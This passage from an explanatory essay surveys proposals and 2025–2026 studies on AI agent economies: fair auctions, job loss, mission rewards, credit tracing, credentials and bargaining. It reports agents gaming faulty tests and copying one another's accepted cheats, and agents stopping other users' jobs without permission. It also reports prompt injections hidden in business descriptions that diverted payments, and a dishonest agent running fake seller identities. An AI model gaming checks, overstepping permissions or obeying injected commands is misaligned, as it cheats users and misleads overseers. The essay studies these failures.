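Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents, for example by hiding commands in their business descriptions. With GPT-4o and two small open models, these commands often diverted all the payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but in some tests it accepted the first offer every time, so a model that resists fraud doesn't necessarily compare offers well. The market was synthetic and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the results suggest that a weak agent can lose its user's whole budget rather than just overpay by a few dollars.

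### People without agents and the price of fairness

Tomašev and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal, including that more capable agents may bid more cleverly and get more out of whatever they win. Ten hours of computing time are worth more to an agent that uses them efficiently, so even identical bundles could leave users with unequal results.

The auction also counts only the preferences of people who take part, so someone who has no agent, or doesn't want one, has no say in how resources are divided. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls for additional mechanisms for these people but doesn't design any. One simple option would be to set aside part of each resource for people who apply directly, although someone would have to decide how much.

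Another objection is that dividing things fairly can reduce the total benefit, a loss known as the "price of fairness". Suppose Ana valued an hour at 6 points and a slot at 4, while Ben's values stayed the same. Giving her everything would produce 100 points in total. Giving her the hours and Ben the slots would produce 90 points and no envy, so the price of fairness would be 10 points. Many people would accept that loss, since the alternative leaves Ben with nothing. But Tomašev and colleagues note that ideas of fairness differ between cultures, which makes it hard to choose one rule for a market that crosses borders.

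### When agents replace workers

Equal credits would not help much with the loss of human jobs, which Tomašev and colleagues call perhaps the most significant challenge of a permeable agent economy. Agents could take over work in accounting, customer service, software development and legal support. The researchers expect new jobs to appear eventually, but in the meantime wages could fall while owners of capital and a small group of skilled professionals collect most of the gains.

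A laid-off accountant can't pay the rent with credits for computing time. If people could exchange the credits for money, they would work as a small basic income. But if people could also buy credits, rich users could get more of them, and budgets in the auction would no longer be equal. Support for workers probably has to come from outside the agent economy.

*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends retraining and a safety net. The safety net could include unemployment insurance, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income is below a set level. If the level were $30,000 and the state paid half the shortfall, someone earning $10,000 would receive another $10,000.

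Jacobs, who co-wrote "Virtual Agent Economies", has since examined such policies more closely with Imas. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They judge each policy by its effects on people's welfare and democratic power, its robustness across scenarios, and its feasibility. A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title uses an automated multi-agent method to assess 24 measures. It recommends phasing in support, with a negative income tax at the centre and targeted industrial policy alongside it. This is meant as a "least regret" strategy for disruption that could range from mild shocks to the end of most human work.

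Income support may not slow the loss of jobs, however. In the economic model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that automates a task saves on wages, but the displaced worker then spends less, and all firms share that loss. Suppose there are ten firms, and automating a task saves one of them $5 but removes $20 of spending. The firm bears only $2 of the loss, so it automates, although the firms together lose more than it saves. The model expresses each firm's choice as

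s − ℓ/N − kα = 0,

where s is the saving per task, ℓ the spending lost, N the number of firms, α the share of tasks the firm automates and k how quickly automation gets more expensive as α rises. A universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount, raises spending whether or not a firm automates. It therefore doesn't appear in the equation and leaves α unchanged. People live better, but firms automate just as much. A tax on each automated task would reduce α, and the model treats basic income as a complement to such a tax. *The AI Layoff Trap* cautions that this result doesn't apply to every design of basic income.

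A negative income tax would work somewhat differently in this model, because it pays people more when their earnings fall and so replaces part of the lost spending. It can also start paying sooner than unemployment insurance. Imas, describing a separate paper with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. An accountant who keeps the job at half the salary gets nothing from unemployment insurance, but would receive a negative income tax payment as soon as the salary fell below the set level.

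## Can markets direct agents toward public goals?

Markets can probably direct agents toward a public goal if someone can easily check whether the agents have met it. Where checking is hard, agents may learn to satisfy the check instead of the goal. In experiments from 2026, that habit spread quickly from one agent to another.

### Missions for agents

The idea of a "mission economy" comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments should set ambitious public goals and shape markets to reach them. Her best-known example is the Apollo programme, in which the American government decided to land people on the Moon and paid many companies to solve the problems involved.

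Tomašev and colleagues propose using markets to direct agents toward public goals. People would agree on a goal through a democratic process, such as cutting plastic pollution, and then attach rewards to it in a currency the agents use. Smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically when certain conditions are met, could check the results and pay the rewards. If priorities changed, officials could adjust the rewards without retraining the agents.

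An agent in such a market only has to respond to the reward, not care about plastic. The researchers suggest that this may be easier than giving agents human values in general.

### Tracing credit through four agents

Suppose a town offers 100 credits for a plan that cuts a school's heating bill by a tenth. Agent 1, the only agent the town deals with, writes the plan using Agent 2's simulation of the building. Agent 2 relies on a weather forecast from Agent 3, which uses past temperature readings from Agent 4.

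Tomašev and colleagues want the payment to flow back along this chain according to how useful each contribution was. Agents that are often useful could then charge more, and each agent would have a reason to specialise in what it does best.

Usefulness is hard to measure. One method is to ask what would have happened without each agent. If the plan needs all four agents, each can claim all 100 credits, and the claims add up to 400. If another agent could have supplied the same forecast as Agent 3, removing Agent 3 changes nothing, so it gets no credit even though the plan needed a forecast.

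A standard solution from game theory is the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds when it joins the team over every order in which the team could have assembled. If all four agents are indispensable, each gets 25 credits. But the calculation requires an estimate of how well every possible subset of the team would have done, and the number of subsets grows from 16 for four agents to more than a million for 20. Nobody can rerun the school's winter to see how the plan would have worked without the forecast.

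The agents could avoid all this by agreeing on prices beforehand, as companies in a supply chain do. But Agent 4 would then get its fee even if its readings were wrong and the plan failed, unless its contract tied the fee to the result.

The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a small market of this kind. Agents bid for the chance to act, gain or lose virtual money according to their contributions, and gradually take on specialised roles. The tasks include mathematics and computer hardware design. This is encouraging evidence that market rules can organise a team of agents, but progress toward a public goal, such as a cleaner river, is much harder to score than a mathematical answer.

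### Local currencies and pilots

A mission can also be local. Citizens, charities, companies and local governments already issue community currencies, which reward people for helping their community. In a time bank, for example, an hour spent gardening for a neighbour earns an hour of help from someone else. According to Tomašev and colleagues, early studies found that such currencies increased participation and social ties but faced obstacles to adoption. Members may hoard the currency, and more people tend to want help than offer it.

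The researchers suggest similar currencies for agents, perhaps tied to a community's shared computing power. Neighbours may agree on a precise goal more easily than whole countries do, and giving each goal its own currency would keep the goals separate.

Their proposed pilots are also local. Besides the campus energy grid, they suggest managing a city's fleet of autonomous delivery vehicles and allocating water in a farming district. These are sensible places to start because meters and delivery records already measure much of what matters. For the same reason, a successful pilot would be weak evidence that markets can advance missions such as protecting biodiversity, which no meter can measure.

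### Five criticisms of missions

Tomašev and colleagues concede that missions have yet to deliver results in many areas where people have proposed them. They cite five criticisms by Kirchherr and colleagues (2023):

- **Normativity bias:** missions treat a goal as obviously right and reduce a complex problem to a simple objective.
- **Top-down governance:** they rely on central authorities, which make mistakes of their own and may undervalue local initiatives.
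- **Stakeholder monotony:** they involve too narrow a range of people and organisations.
- **Winner-picking:** they favour particular industries or solutions over whatever works best.
- **Unintended consequences:** progress on one goal can harm another, for instance when an environmental mission slows growth in poorer countries.

The researchers reply with a conjecture that agents may be easier to coordinate than people, whose motives are more complex. This mostly doesn't address the criticisms, which are about how people choose and frame the goal. If the goal is bad, easily coordinated agents will reach it faster. The researchers' better answer is to reward outcomes rather than methods, which would reduce winner-picking.

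Agents that react predictably can also cause trouble by all reacting the same way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes experiments in which drivers received a shared message about what other drivers would do. Many agents avoided the emptier road, presumably because they expected everyone else to take it. People's choices varied more. In one mixed group, people's trips averaged 44 minutes and agents' trips averaged 80. A public body that steers agents with a single signal could therefore cause too many of them to change course at once.

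### Earning the reward without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting flaws in the measure of success. In the farming district, an agent that earns credits for using less water could switch to a well without a meter. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call for careful reward design.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how such cheating spreads. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. An honest agent could either submit a correct solution that failed or report the faulty test.

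Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too.

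Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

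This is a problem for a mission economy, where every payment shows that the system has accepted the work. Tomašev and colleagues also want tamper-proof records of what agents do. If other agents can read those records, a cheat that earned a reward stays on record permanently for them to copy. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. A water district could use surprise inspections for the same purpose.

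The choice of model matters a great deal, though. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't show that one company's models are safe in general.

All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Cheating also didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, it spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. The agents earned no money, and payment could make cheating more tempting, although a market could fine or exclude agents that cheat.

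### Knowing whom to trust

A market can keep out an agent that cheats only if participants can recognise it when it returns. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent a decentralised identifier, a unique name that the agent or its owner controls without a central registry. The identifier points to a file with the agent's public keys, which others use to check its digital signatures. An agent could use the same identifier on every platform, so its record would carry over from one to another.

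Verifiable credentials would supply that record. A credential is a cryptographically signed statement about an agent. Suppose an online marketplace (the issuer) signs a statement that a seller's agent has completed 500 sales. The seller's agent (the holder) stores the statement, and a buyer's agent (the verifier) checks the signature. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it, but the buyer still has to decide whether to trust the marketplace.

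An agent's reputation could then be a collection of credentials from many issuers. Regulators could revoke credentials after misconduct and perhaps ban trade with unregistered agents. To protect privacy, an agent could use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a claim without revealing the information behind it. For example, a buyer's agent could show that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its whole budget.

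A credential is only as reliable as the check behind it. If an automated test accepts a cheat, as in Vaid's experiments, the cheat could earn a genuine credential. Some of the proposed identifiers are disposable, which is useful for agents that do a single job, but a dishonest seller could also discard one as soon as its reputation suffers.

### A market with fake sellers

The other simulation in Karten and colleagues' *Agent Bazaar*, "The Lemon Market", tests whether buyers can cope with such sellers. Twelve sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers over 50 steps. One dishonest agent runs several of the seller identities, a tactic known as a Sybil attack. The agent sells only poor cars but describes them as better ones, using a different writing style for each identity.

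Buyers see a few listings and each seller's reputation, the share of its last ten votes that were positive. They learn a car's true quality only after paying. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, so someone who pays $45,000 for one described as mint loses $40,000. If an identity's reputation falls below 0.3, the dishonest agent replaces it with a new identity whose reputation starts at 0.8.

When 3 of the 12 sellers were fake, they took less than 5% of revenue. When 9 were fake, they took between 10% and 17%, depending on the buyers' model. That is well below their three-quarters share of the sellers, so the buyers avoided much of the fraud. They did this partly by buying less. Bids fell from about ten per step with 3 fake sellers to six with 9, so honest sellers probably lost business too.

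Buyers didn't consistently use reputations when choosing sellers, even though honest sellers' reputations were nearly perfect and fake sellers' fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. When there were 6 fake sellers, telling buyers to compare each listing's price, description and reputation cut the fraudulent share of revenue by roughly 30% for those running on Gemini.

The simulation also makes fraud rather easy, because a fake seller whose reputation has dropped after a few bad sales can get a better one by starting a new identity. A market could start newcomers at a low score or require a deposit, though either would make it harder for honest newcomers to enter. Proof of personhood could limit how many identities one person gets, but a company may have good reasons to run hundreds of agents.

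### The case for letting agents bargain

A market that keeps out fraud may still not be the best way to coordinate agents. To support using markets, Tomašev and colleagues cite a traffic model by Geffner and colleagues (2025). In that model, a planner that directly controls most vehicles can't find a strategy that both makes participation worthwhile for everyone and withstands competition, and the greatest overall benefit requires decentralised competition.

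That result applies to one traffic problem, and others have different results. In a textbook case, 100 drivers choose between a long road that always takes 60 minutes and a short road that takes 0.6 minutes for each driver on it. The short road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the trip lasts 60 minutes. If half took each road, those on the short road would need only 30 minutes and the average would fall to 45. Competing drivers would split this way only if someone set the right price, which is a toll on the short road worth 30 minutes of a driver's time.

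In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, argues that agents could find such prices themselves. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap enough. Governments impose blunt rules because bargaining usually costs too much, but agents could make it almost free.

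Suppose a child with asthma lives on a busy street. The family's agent announces a price for driving a diesel truck past the house, and the truck's agent either pays or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the price drops to zero.

The obvious problem is that if a developer needs ten homeowners to agree to a new building, any of them can hold out for a very high price. Krier proposes that the owners privately state the least they would accept and that software combine these figures into a single offer. All of them would get the same price, so an owner would supposedly gain nothing by exaggerating.

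But that isn't true of the owner whose figure sets the price. If nine owners would accept $10,000 and the tenth $20,000, the developer can satisfy everyone by paying each owner $20,000, or $200,000 in total. If the tenth owner claims to need $30,000 and the developer can afford $300,000, the deal still goes through and the tenth owner gains an extra $10,000. Krier also suggests taxing people on the value they claim, which would make exaggeration costly, but someone with the power to tax would have to enforce it.

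Bargaining also favours people with money. A poor family may value clean air as much as a rich one but be unable to refuse a small payment for giving it up. Krier would therefore leave some community decisions to equal votes and let thousands of residents bargain as a group. Even so, the law must first establish whether the truck's operator has to pay the family or the family has to pay the operator to keep the truck away. Future generations, who have a large stake in goals such as a stable climate, have no agents to bargain for them.

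### One shared agent or one for each user

Easy communication alone doesn't produce good bargains. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent that served a whole group with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings, including a clinic's calendar and group bookings.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an AI usage budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. In larger teams, many agents never acted. Some models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission.

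Better rules closed much of the gap between separate agents and a single coordinator. When the researchers added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight users did better than they had with the coordinator. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

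This is strong evidence against giving everyone an agent and leaving the agents to coordinate on their own, but weaker evidence against markets, because the agents coordinated through messages rather than prices. In a market, an agent with an urgent job could pay the others to wait, and nobody knows whether that would have worked as well as a single coordinator. A coordinator also requires every user to trust it with their requests, which is easier in a research group than among rival companies.

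### Firms that outgrow the market

Agents might also coordinate inside very large companies. Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone, and a common answer is that coordination gets harder as a firm grows. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model what happens if AI agents escape this limit. In their simplest example, the size at which a firm produces the most per worker is

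m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1,

where y measures how well its members coordinate. At 0.75, the value for most of the humans in the example, the best size is 6. At 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once y reaches 1, the limit disappears and a larger firm always produces more per worker.

If agents crossed that threshold, a few giant firms could replace much of the trade between them with internal management. A city could still offer rewards for public goals, but few firms might compete for them, and each would have more power to negotiate the terms. Governing those firms might then matter more than designing the market.

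Imas and colleagues present this as a scenario rather than a forecast, and they think current agents are still fairly poor at coordinating. They also call the example's formula somewhat "ad hoc". In their model, firms shrink again at even higher levels of ability, because fewer agents can supply the whole market.

### Institutions that human economies never had

The choice may be wider than markets, coordinators and firms. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, point out that familiar institutions assume people, who have to learn skills and can't copy them. They simulate three sets of rules for what happens when someone copies an agent's skill at planning routes:

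- The copy becomes an independent supplier and keeps what it earns.
- The original owner licenses the copy and gets paid for its work, while the temporary agent that does the job never has an account.
- The copy becomes a successor that shares the original's duties. Whichever of them does a job gets paid, and the duty ends for both.

All 64 jobs went exactly the same way under each set of rules, and only the participants' rights, duties and payments differed. The choice of rules affects credit tracing. If Agent 4 in the heating example is a copy, the town needs a rule for whether the copy or the original's owner gets its share. The choice also affects Sybil attacks, because copying an agent becomes a way to collect more credits if every copy counts as a new participant with its own share.

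The simulation shows that such rules can run, but Gurney and Morstatter say it doesn't show whether the rules are efficient or give agents good incentives. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the failures in 1,642 records of AI teams at work and finds that nearly all fit problems that human organisations also face. This suggests that a new institution for agents would still have to solve those problems, even if it solved them in ways that no human organisation could.
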